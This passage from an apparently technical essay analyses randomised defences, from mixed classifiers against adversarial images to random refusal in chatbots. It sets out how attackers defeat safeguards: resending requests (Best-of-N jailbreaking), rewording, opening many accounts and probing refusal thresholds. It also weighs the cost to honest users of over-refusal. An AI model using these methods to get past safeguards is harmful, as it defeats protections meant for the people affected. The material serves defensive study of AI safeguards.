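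Pinot and colleagues then proved that for any fixed classifier h₁, some mixture does better. The mixture sometimes uses a second classifier, h₂, the best response to the best attack on h₁. When the attacker's penalty is based on the share of pictures altered, the theorem gives h₂ a probability below both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that beats only h₂ then succeeds too rarely to outweigh the penalty, while attacks on h₁ succeed slightly less often than before. The theorem covers only attackers who don't randomise, but an attacker who moves second doesn't need to randomise.

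The proof also limits the gain. The old attack still works whenever the defender draws h₁, so the attacker's payoff can't fall by more than the probability of h₂, which is less than λ. As the penalty on attacks approaches zero, so does the guaranteed gain.

The experimental results looked much more impressive. Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first, and used the first 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 0.83 to 0.80. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.40. The theorem cannot explain these gains, because the PGD attacker has no penalty for altering a picture.

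Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty for attacking and let both sides randomise. In their opening example, inputs lie at three points on a line. Half are blue and lie at 0, a quarter are red and lie at −1, and a quarter are red and lie at +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ labels inputs to the left of −1/2 red and all others blue, while f₂ labels inputs to the right of +1/2 red and all others blue.

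Without an attacker, each classifier is wrong about a quarter of the inputs. With one, each is wrong about all of them. Against f₁, for example, the attacker moves the blue inputs to −1 and the red inputs at −1 to 0, and f₁ already gets the red inputs at +1 wrong. Now let the defender toss a fair coin between f₁ and f₂. The attacker can still move every red input to 0, where both classifiers answer "blue". But a blue input has to go left to beat f₁ and right to beat f₂, so the attack on it works only half the time. The risk under attack falls from 1 to

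1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The attacker can also toss a coin between left and right, in which case the defender does equally well with f₁ or f₂. The two coin tosses are therefore best responses to each other, as long as the defender has only f₁ and f₂.

A defender with more options can do better without randomising. A classifier that always answers "blue" is wrong only on the red half of the inputs, whatever the attacker does, so its risk is 1/2. No classifier can improve on that, because the attacker can move all the red inputs to 0, where they look the same as the blue ones. Since f₁ and f₂ never both answer "red", the defender can even build this classifier from them by running both and answering "red" only if both do.

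Meunier and colleagues also proved a minimax theorem for the general game. The defender chooses a probability distribution μ over classifiers. The attacker chooses a distribution Q of altered inputs, which it can produce by moving each input, at random if it likes, by up to a distance ε without changing its true label. The theorem states that

inf over μ of max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[loss].

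In other words, the duality gap, the difference between the two sides, is zero. The theorem assumes that:

- the loss is measurable, never negative and never above some fixed bound
- for each classifier, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input
- the inputs form a complete, separable metric space in which every closed ball is compact, as ordinary finite-dimensional space does, and the classifiers' parameters form a complete, separable metric space.

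An error count satisfies the conditions on the loss if the classifier's score varies continuously and a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender has one if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, or if there are finitely many classifiers. An error count usually isn't lower semicontinuous, so with a continuum of neural networks the defender may have no optimal strategy, only strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value of the game.

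Like von Neumann's theorem, this one does not settle whether a mixture beats the best fixed choice. Meunier and colleagues show that the defender does not need to mix if the loss and the set of parameters are convex, which agrees with Jensen's inequality. But they cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, mixtures of up to four networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over 1%, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long to train.

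### When a fixed rule does as well

The three-point example is typical of problems with two classes. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) showed that for every random classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well under attack.

For any random classifier that labels inputs "red" or "blue", some fixed classifier has no higher risk under attack. Let p(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "red" at x. For any cutoff s between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that answers "red" when p(x) is above s. Take a red input and let m be the lowest value of p within the attacker's reach. The random classifier gets this input wrong with probability 1 − m. The fixed classifier gets it wrong if s is at least m, which also happens with probability 1 − m if we draw s uniformly between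 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for blue inputs, using the highest value of p within reach. The average risk of the fixed classifiers therefore equals the risk of the random one, so at least one of them is no worse.

In the three-point example, a cutoff below 1/2 gives the rule "red if either classifier outputs red", which has a risk of 1. A higher cutoff gives the rule "red if both do", which has a risk of 1/2. The coin toss has a risk of 3/4, the average of these two risks.

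A guard classifier also has two answers, allow and block, so this result bears on random refusal. It is consistent with the gains in the two earlier games, because the argument assumes that the attacker knows exactly which inputs beat which classifier, that attacking carries no penalty, and that every success does the same harm. The first assumption fails in the two-filter game, where the attacker knew only the success rates of A1 and A2, and the third fails in the threshold game, where some requests did more harm than others. Pinot and colleagues' theorem drops the second by penalising the attacker for attacking. Where all three assumptions hold, some fixed rule is as good as refusing at random, although the defender may have to run every filter on every request to apply it.

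Gnecco-Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that, with three or more classes, randomising can beat every fixed classifier, but only if the data meet certain conditions. For example, suppose three equally likely inputs of different classes sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but can't move all three to the same point. A fixed classifier has to give one answer at each midpoint, so at least one input in every pair is vulnerable. At most one of the three is therefore safe, and the risk is at least 2/3. If the classifier instead picks at each midpoint, with equal probability, between the classes of the two inputs that can reach it, the attacker succeeds on each input half the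 time and the risk is 1/2.

### What better attacks did to the figures

Pinot and colleagues had followed the advice to attack the average. They knew the probability of choosing each of their two networks, so they could compute the average loss exactly instead of sampling. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can miss adversarial examples.

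Suppose a defender uses two classifiers equally often, and their boundaries are straight and at right angles to each other. Each boundary is 0.8 away from the picture, and the attacker can move the picture by 1. A step straight towards one boundary crosses it and fools the randomised classifier half the time. But the gradient of the average loss points diagonally between the two boundaries, and a step of length 1 in that direction covers only about 0.71 towards each. An attack that follows the gradient therefore crosses neither boundary, which makes the picture look safe.

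Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each network it estimates the shortest way across the boundary, adjusts the alteration accordingly, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. They retrained mixtures by Pinot and colleagues' method and attacked them both ways:

| Pictures | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, attack on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
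|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the better attack, every mixture did worse than the single network it was supposed to improve on. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of using each network on CIFAR-10, using the first network every time worked best.

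Another test used three networks trained to have different weaknesses, and each withstood about 87% of the attacks made against the others. If each alteration could fool only one of the three, choosing each network equally often would give an accuracy of at least 67%. ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so the altered pictures fooled, on average, more than two and a half of the three networks. An attack built for one network may fail on another even when the attacker could find a different alteration that fools both.

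Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their risks under attack. Let d be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same alteration. Mixing helps if and only if

d > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture is then a fair coin toss, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − d). In the three-point example, both risks are 1 and d is 1/2, so the mixture's risk is again 3/4. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better classifier. Unequal odds, such as the 40:60 in the two-filter game, are never uniquely best here, because each alteration either always fools a given classifier or never does.

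The original experiment was a poor candidate for mixing because its second network, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, fails on every attacked picture. We can use this to check the published figure of 0.55. The first network failed on 58% of attacked pictures, and the defender used it 80% of the time. An attacker who aims at the first network where it is vulnerable and at the second everywhere else succeeds with probability

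0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548.

The mixture's true accuracy was therefore at most about 45%.

For a larger ensemble with risks η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that no mixture can have a risk below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on up to η_M/M. Four networks that each fail on half of the attacked pictures could reduce the risk to 12.5% only if the attacker could never fool two at once. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so the risks of real ensembles remain far above this limit.

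### Repeated tries and frozen noise

All of these results are for a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. It calls the resulting weakness the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something. The attacker needs only the classifier's answers, not a gradient or any knowledge of the defence.

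Let p be the probability that a classifier with fresh draws gets a particular input right. It gets the input right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. A copy with a fixed draw gives the same answer every time, so further tries don't change its accuracy. Averaged over inputs and over the choice of draw, that accuracy is the mean of p. Since p is at most 1,

mean of pᴺ ≤ mean of p.

For more than one try, the inequality is strict unless p is 0 or 1 for almost every input. If p is 0.9 for every picture, both versions are 90% accurate on the first try. After ten tries, the version with fresh draws has been right every time on only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the pictures, while the fixed version has been right every time on 90%. The inequality holds only on average, although Lucas and colleagues write it as if it held for each input separately. The fixed version gets the same 10% of the pictures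 wrong on every try, including pictures that fresh draws would usually get right.

The first test used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. It used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture to compare fresh noise for each prediction with noise that stayed the same. As the number of tries grew, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise, even at the published setting of 100 copies per vote.

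A defender might accept this drawback if unpredictability made each attack much harder to construct. To test whether it does, Lucas and colleagues made deterministic copies of three published defences by fixing the random seed, then attacked both the originals and the copies with PGD.

- For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once about five noisy copies took part in the vote. Most of the protection came from combining several predictions.
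- The second defence adds noise and then uses an energy-based model, which scores how typical a picture is, to nudge the picture towards something more typical. The random and deterministic versions were nearly identical.
- The third, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images. It had 88% accuracy under attack when fully random, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns it matched the random original.

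Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness is not what makes these defences robust. That is convincing for the first two, but less so for DiffPure, where freezing the noise lowered robustness by 21 percentage points. The unpredictability may have protected the classifier, or the changing noise may only have disrupted PGD's search, as random resizing did until attackers targeted the average over many resizings. The experiment does not settle which, but the second explanation is plausible because robustness recovered with only two or three noise patterns, and an attacker could easily prepare for so few.

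Fixing the noise also undermines the certificate that randomised smoothing can provide, which is a guarantee that no alteration below a certain size will change the answer. The guarantee relies on the noise being a fresh random sample, so it lapses if the attacker knows the seed. In the tests, though, attackers who knew the fixed noise did essentially no better. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) partly addresses the loss of the guarantee by proving that a majority vote over draws fixed in advance can be nearly as robust as the random original, if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker.

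Lucas and colleagues also complain that randomness makes defences hard to evaluate. With a deterministic defence, a researcher can search a small slice of the space around a picture point by point and check whether a gradient attack has missed anything. They did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence. A single run of PGD, a gradient attack, found only 63% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while the point-by-point search found 95%. Pinot and colleagues' mixture shows the danger, since its apparent advantage lasted only until someone designed an attack for it. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a deterministic version of it.

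### What remains of the case for mixing

Choosing between classifiers at random has not become a standard defence. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) lists two broad approaches to robustness, adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Smoothing uses random noise, but its answer becomes more predictable as the number of noisy copies of the input in the vote grows, whereas a mixed strategy is meant to be unpredictable.

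Mixing still helps modestly when computing power is limited. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained networks specifically for use in a mixture and tested them with a version of ARC. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of four medium-sized networks had 52.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.7% for one such network. Most of that gain needed no special training, since four networks trained separately from different starting points reached 51.4%. A deterministic ensemble that ran all four networks on every picture and combined their scores also reached 52.1%, but used four times as much computation as the mixture. The mixture runs only one network per picture, though it has to keep all four in memory.

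This is the same justification that the filter lottery needed, that the defender doesn't have the resources to run everything. It also depends on the attacker having only one try. Suppose an altered picture fools just one of the four networks, and the defender picks a network at random for each try. The attacker succeeds with probability 25% on the first try, 68% within four tries and 94% within ten. Resubmitting the same picture to the deterministic ensemble doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

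## Random refusal when the attacker can try again

Unless the company bans or slows the account, a jailbreaker who is refused can send the same request again, and a system that refuses at random may then answer it. Lucas and colleagues found this weakness in randomised image classifiers. For chatbots, retrying removes most of the benefit that randomising had in the single-attempt games.

### One success is enough

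Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. It fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, so the attacker's chance of at least one success grows from 1% on one attempt to about 60% over 90. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a defence that halves p only doubles that number.

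The formula only covers attempts up to the first success, which is the right measure when the harm comes from disclosing information. An attacker who has received a working recipe can save and copy it, so later refusals don't undo the disclosure.

Random refusal helps the defender when an attack needs the model to comply repeatedly. If an attack has five steps, an AI agent complies with each one independently with probability p, and any refusal ends the task, then the attacker succeeds with probability p⁵, which is about 3% when p is 0.5. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates drop by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to work on more than one attempt, although their own method of writing jailbreaks recovered the loss. The defender's advantage also disappears if the attacker can retry each refused step, because five steps at p = 0.5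 then take only ten attempts on average.

The formula also assumes that a refusal leaves the next attempt's chances unchanged. This is reasonable if every attempt starts a new conversation, but not if the attacker continues the same one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine production models for unflattering opinions about kinds of institution, either directly or after the model had refused an exaggerated version of the same question. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after the refusal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. An attacker can continue the conversation or start a new one, whichever works better.

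### The threshold game with ten attempts

In the threshold game with c = 0.5, the optimal mixture answers a request of severity y above 0.135 with probability 0.135/y, which holds the expected harm of a single attempt to 0.135. Now let the attacker try ten times against a threshold that the system draws afresh each time, and count only the most harmful answer obtained. An attacker who keeps asking for severity y can expect

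y × [1 − (1 − 0.135/y)¹⁰].

This now varies with y, rising from 0.135 at the bottom of the range to 0.766 just below y = 1. The mixture had made severe requests unattractive by answering them rarely, but repeated attempts make an answer more likely. The attacker gains nothing more by varying the severity between attempts.

Refusing honest users still contributes 0.297, so the total payoff is 1.06, up from 0.432 with one attempt. Blocking everything would have given a payoff of 0.5. The mixture is already worse than that by the second attempt, with a total of 0.549.

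A defender who expects ten attempts could keep the fresh draws but answer less often. To hold the expected harm from a repeated request at some level v, the system must answer each attempt with probability

1 − (1 − v/y)^(1/N).

For v = 0.135 and ten attempts, the most severe requests get an answer 1.4% of the time instead of 13.5%. This also turns away many more honest users, so the defender does better with a different v for each number of attempts:

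| Attempts | Attacker's expected gain against the original mixture | Total loss with the original mixture | Lowest total loss with fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.549 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.517 | 0.814 | 0.4995 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 1.063 | 0.499998 |

The last column favours the defender because it assumes an attacker who only repeats the same request. Even so, the defender's advantage over blocking everything shrinks from 0.068 with one attempt to 0.018 with two and about 0.000002 with ten, at which point the defender is in effect blocking everything.

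### What the theorem promises over ten attempts

This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which concerns mixtures over complete plans. When the attacker has ten attempts, a plan for the defender covers all ten, for example as a list of ten thresholds, and the theorem guarantees an optimal mixture over such plans. The defender could instead solve the one-attempt game and redraw from its solution ten times, which is also a mixture over ten-attempt plans, but the theorem doesn't show that this mixture is optimal. The optimal mixture may correlate the draws, so that a refusal on one attempt makes a refusal on the next more likely.

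If honest users send each request once, the value of the ten-attempt game is between 0.432 and 0.5. The defender can block everything and lose 0.5, while the attacker can secure 0.432 by playing the one-attempt strategy and stopping after a single try. A defender who redraws the one-attempt mixture loses 1.06 against the attacker's best response. This loss exceeds the value of the game by at least 0.56, and the difference is the strategy's exploitability.

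A system that treats every request as new can't correlate its draws, so the table's last column is the best it can hope for.

### Why success rises slowly in practice

Language models already behave somewhat randomly, so researchers have measured how repeated attempts affect real systems. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), an automated attacker randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 versions of each. People checked the answers that a classifier had flagged as harmful.

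The models are now old, but the way success grew with more attempts is still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack got answers to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%. For Claude, a hundred times as many attempts less than doubled the success rate. If every request had the same p, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply near-certain success after 1,000.

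Requests differ in p, and the attack success rate of a benchmark averages over them:

1 − mean of (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The mean of (1 − p)ᴺ is then 1/(N + 1), so 9% of requests are still unanswered after ten attempts. If p were 0.5 for every request, which gives the same average p, only 0.1% would be unanswered. The gap arises because requests with a high p are usually answered in the first few attempts, and most of those left have a very small p.

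Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain a puzzle in the Best-of-N results. Hughes and colleagues had found that the average success rate roughly follows a power law,

−log(success rate) ≈ aN^(−b),

whereas the formula for a single request implies that its failure rate falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on individual requests. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), so that enough requests have a tiny chance of success. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since the attack eventually broke it on every request, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

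A model's accidental randomness leaves some requests with p close to zero, and an attacker usually has to repeat these many times to get an answer. Deliberate random refusal raises p for these requests, so repetition succeeds sooner. In the threshold game with c = 0.5, the optimal mixture answers even the most severe requests 13.5% of the time. At most 23% of requests would then still be refused after ten attempts, and fewer than one in a million after a hundred.

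Removing all randomness from the model would not stop repeated attempts from working either, because changes to the prompt provide enough variation for some to succeed. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to 0, success rates fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Even so, a text prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, so the attack rarely found a reliable jailbreak.

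Resending also strengthens more deliberate attacks. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) divided the attacker's budget between improving a prompt and drawing more answers to it. Adding repeated draws to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37% and made them up to a hundred times as efficient.

### The dispute over the power law

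Researchers agree that more attempts help the attacker, but they disagree about how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. This matters to a developer who tests a model with 100 attempts per request and wants to predict the success rate at 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, defend the power law. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests still unanswered is then approximately

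[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. A small α means that many requests have p near zero. If α is 0.4, for example, halving the unanswered share takes 5.7 times as many attempts. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted success rates at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack can be weaker than another on the first attempt and overtake it by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly.

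Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the law. In their formula the unanswered share is proportional to

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The second factor matters only if μ is positive, which happens when even the safest requests keep some minimum chance of a harmful answer. In their experiments on Llama and OLMo models, success grew slowly under plain requests and exponentially under optimised attack prompts. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even under attack.

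In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the switch to an exponential. Biroli attacked small open-weight models with up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful prompt. The exponent rose without settling, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli's alternative has fewer requests with extremely small p than a Beta distribution does, so the last requests are answered after fewer attempts. Fitted to at most 100 variations per prompt, it predicted the share of requests still unanswered at larger budgets to within about 23% on two Qwen models. The method of Feng and colleagues was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other.

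Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the size of the benchmark. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attacker has succeeded on all the others, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate divided by the length of the list, and it falls exponentially with further attempts. Smaller random subsets of the prompts entered the exponential phase earlier, as this explanation predicts.

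Biroli's case against a fixed exponent is strong, because the predictions held at budgets a hundred times larger than those used for the fit. The case against Halder and colleagues is less conclusive, because an optimised attack prompt probably raises p for the hardest request too, so the exponential phase would start sooner even if the benchmark's size were the whole explanation. Running the same attack on much longer lists of requests could distinguish the two accounts, since only Biroli's predicts that the exponential phase will keep moving to larger N as the list grows.

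For the developer with 100 attempts per request, a power law is the riskier assumption. If Biroli is right, a power law overstates how many requests the model will still refuse after an attacker has tried many times.

### When the safeguard draws again

In Larsen's test of harmful prompts, changing only the random seed at temperature 1 altered the outcome for 13–24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, outcomes still changed for 5–12%, partly because of hardware rounding differences and inconsistent judging. The unstable prompts were mostly borderline ones. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell into the same category. On Llama 3.1 8B, this was true of 89% of requests for copyrighted text, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts into these groups by keyword, so the figures are rough, but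 they suggest that simply repeating a prompt works best where the harm is mildest.

Larsen studied models without extra safeguards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested what happens when the safeguard's own decision is random. They took 100 harmful behaviours from a standard benchmark, disguised each request in a fixed way, and drew 100 answers to each. The defences included a self-check, which instructs the model to assess the request and then answer or refuse in the same response, and a separate guard classifier.

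On Gemma-2-9B, 99.8% of individual draws produced nothing harmful under the self-check, compared with 95.6% under the guard. But an attacker with 100 attempts got harmful answers for 12 of the 100 behaviours under the self-check and 10 under the guard. This gap is too small to show which defence is better against a persistent attacker, but the results show that a much better score on single draws need not carry over to repeated ones. The 99.8% and 95.6% figures include requests that the model itself refused, so they don't measure how accurately either defence detects harm.

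Under the repeated-attempt formula, the self-check would have lost about 21 behaviours and the guard 99 if every behaviour had had the same p. The guard actually let through about 444 harmful answers on ten behaviours, or 44 per behaviour, and none on the other 90. The self-check let through only about 23 harmful answers, roughly two for each behaviour it lost. A test with a single attempt would have missed most of those.

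Zhang and colleagues then lowered the model's temperature from 1 to 0, which makes the self-check's verdict nearly deterministic. For comparison they used a defence that puts the same question to a separate model whose temperature is always 0. The table gives the number of behaviours lost within 100 attempts, before and after the change:

| Model | No defence | Self-check | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
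| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness helped the self-check far more than it helped the undefended model or the separate checker. This comparison is close to a direct test of random refusal against an attacker who can try again, and the randomness helped the attacker. The undefended column matters because temperature also affects how willing the model is to answer. On the largest model, the difference between the self-check and the separate checker could be due to chance.

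A fixed verdict still gives the attacker one chance with each different text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the guard lost 13 behaviours when the attacker kept sending the same text and 57 when each attempt used new wording. The self-check lost 67 and 74 in the same comparison. Rewording made little difference to it because its verdicts already varied when the text stayed the same.

### How scoring changes the rates

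All these rates depend on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, and repeated attempts create more chances for the judge to make a mistake, as well as the model. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 100 such answers with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer could then appear to fail on most requests.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the attack success rate depends on the judge. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, unchanged, at a common default temperature of 0.8. A keyword search, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a larger language model following a detailed scoring guide gave 50%. Reading the answers by hand gave about 42%, though the reader applied no formal criteria. Many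 of the keyword search's extra successes were incoherent text.

Even the lowest of these figures is a large increase from zero, which is what all three automated judges scored the model when the researchers asked for one answer to each of the same 50 requests. The researchers hypothesise that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They don't treat this as established, because drawing many answers also gives a judge more nonsense to misjudge.

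Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on another model, Vicuna. The first led by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but trailed by 16% to 66% when they allowed each attack up to five candidate answers. They had also cut the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the attempt limit may not explain the whole reversal.

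Other studies have found similar problems with automated judges. In Biroli's blind check of 500 answers, people confirmed only 14% of the answers that the main judge flagged as harmful, and 79% of those that a stricter judge flagged. Biroli's conclusions about the curve's shape held under both judges, but the absolute rates differed. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the successes that contained specific, usable detail, the total in their main test of the self-check on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67 behaviours to 24.

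These corrections considerably lower the estimated harm from repetition, but random refusal still fails in the threshold game, where the harm of each answer is known exactly and no judge is involved.

### Honest users also try again

Honest users who are refused at random can also ask again, but the loss of 1.06 in the threshold game assumes that they don't. With one attempt, the optimal mixture refuses 59% of honest requests. If honest users try up to ten times, only 7% of their requests end without an answer, and the loss from refusals falls from 0.297 to 0.036. The total loss is then 0.80, which is still worse than blocking everything. If everyone had two attempts, the total would stay just below 0.5, but a third would push it above.

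This calculation leaves out the time and effort of trying again. If everyone persisted until they got an answer, the average honest request would take 3.8 attempts. An attacker can automate the retries, but a person with an ordinary question has to sit through the refusals.

Many people would presumably give up after a random refusal, though some would try again. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes both reactions in students' chat logs. One student asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question in its own voice, and ChatGPT replied that it had no personal experience. The student reworded the question as a request for advice and soon had a usable answer. Another student, after ChatGPT said it could not see some images, replied with an insult and left. These replies concerned what ChatGPT could do, not safety, but a person who meets a random safety refusal faces the same choice.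 Anyone who tries again will probably get an answer, so random refusal mainly stops people who give up easily, and jailbreakers tend to be persistent.

Refusing often may also damage trust in the system as a whole. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may read an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. It notes that researchers have paid little attention to how often users encounter refusals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

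Current models seem to refuse honest users at random only rarely, so deliberately randomising refusals would add to a problem that is now small. In August 2026, Jordan gave six production models about 7,000 benign or controversial prompts, then drew four new answers to each prompt that a model had refused. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model, at most about 2% of the total, drew a mixture of refusals and other replies.

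Honest users do better by changing a refused request than by repeating it. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, so that they asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. Of these, 263 were no longer refused. This helps users who want to understand the topic, but not those who legitimately need the code itself.

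## Keeping the random choice fixed and limiting attempts

A defender can respond to repeated attempts by keeping the same random draw, so that asking again changes nothing, or by stopping the attacker from asking again. Both require the defender to recognise that two requests belong together, because they have the same text or come from the same conversation or person.

### How long a draw lasts

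The system can fix the draw for each input by hashing the text of the request together with a secret key. The resulting number looks random to anyone without the key, but the same text always produces the same number and therefore the same threshold. A defender can also draw once for a session, an account or a whole deployment.

| Draw fixed for each | How an attacker gets a new draw | What probing reveals |
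|---|---|---|
| Input | Reword the request | Whether the system answers that wording |
| Session | Start a new conversation | The threshold for the rest of the conversation |
| Account | Open a new account | The threshold for that account |
| Deployment | Wait until the company changes the key | The threshold that everyone faces |

Reusing one random draw for each input stops an attacker from gaining by repeating the same text, which is the weakness that Lucas and colleagues found in fresh draws. In the threshold game with c = 0.5, the expected harm from an attacker who keeps sending the same text is 0.135 however often it tries, so the total loss stays at 0.432. But ten rewordings get ten separate draws, which bring the loss back to 1.06. The system could ignore differences in spelling and capital letters when it computes the random number, but a paraphrase would still get a new one.

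*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) avoids fresh draws for the same reason. It distorts the feedback that attackers use to search for adversarial examples by trial and error. A random version would return one of two values for each query, and an attacker could repeat the query until both had appeared. According to the paper, this takes five queries on average when the values are equally likely. If the draws are independent, the average is three, because the first query shows one value and it takes two more, on average, to see the other.

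Fixing the draw for each account protects against rewording, but an attacker with many accounts can search for one with a lenient threshold. The optimal mixture sets the threshold at 1 with probability 0.135, so an attacker who sends one very severe request from each new account will need 7.4 accounts on average to find one that answers it. Attackers can get far more accounts than that. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, cite a campaign to copy Anthropic's Claude that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and under this mixture more than 3,000 of those would have had a threshold of 1. Honest users usually have only one account. Half of them would get a threshold below 0.27, and the system would refuse at least 73% of their requests for as long as they kept that account.

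If the company makes one random draw for a whole deployment, an attacker can't get a different draw by going elsewhere. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) proposes this for image classifiers, using a secret key that the defender chooses before training and keeps afterwards. The attacker may know the training data and the classifier's architecture, but not the key. The drawback is that once one attacker finds the threshold and publishes it, every other attacker can use it until the company changes the key.

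### What probing gives away

If the draw stays the same for a session, account or deployment, each reply narrows down the threshold. Suppose the system answers a request of severity 0.3 and refuses one of severity 0.4. The threshold must lie between them, and the attacker can keep halving the gap. An attacker who can probe freely will eventually ask for something just below the threshold, so the expected harm is the average threshold, 0.406. Adding 0.297 for refusing honest users gives a total of 0.703. That is better for the defender than ten fresh draws but worse than blocking everything, which gives a total of 0.5.

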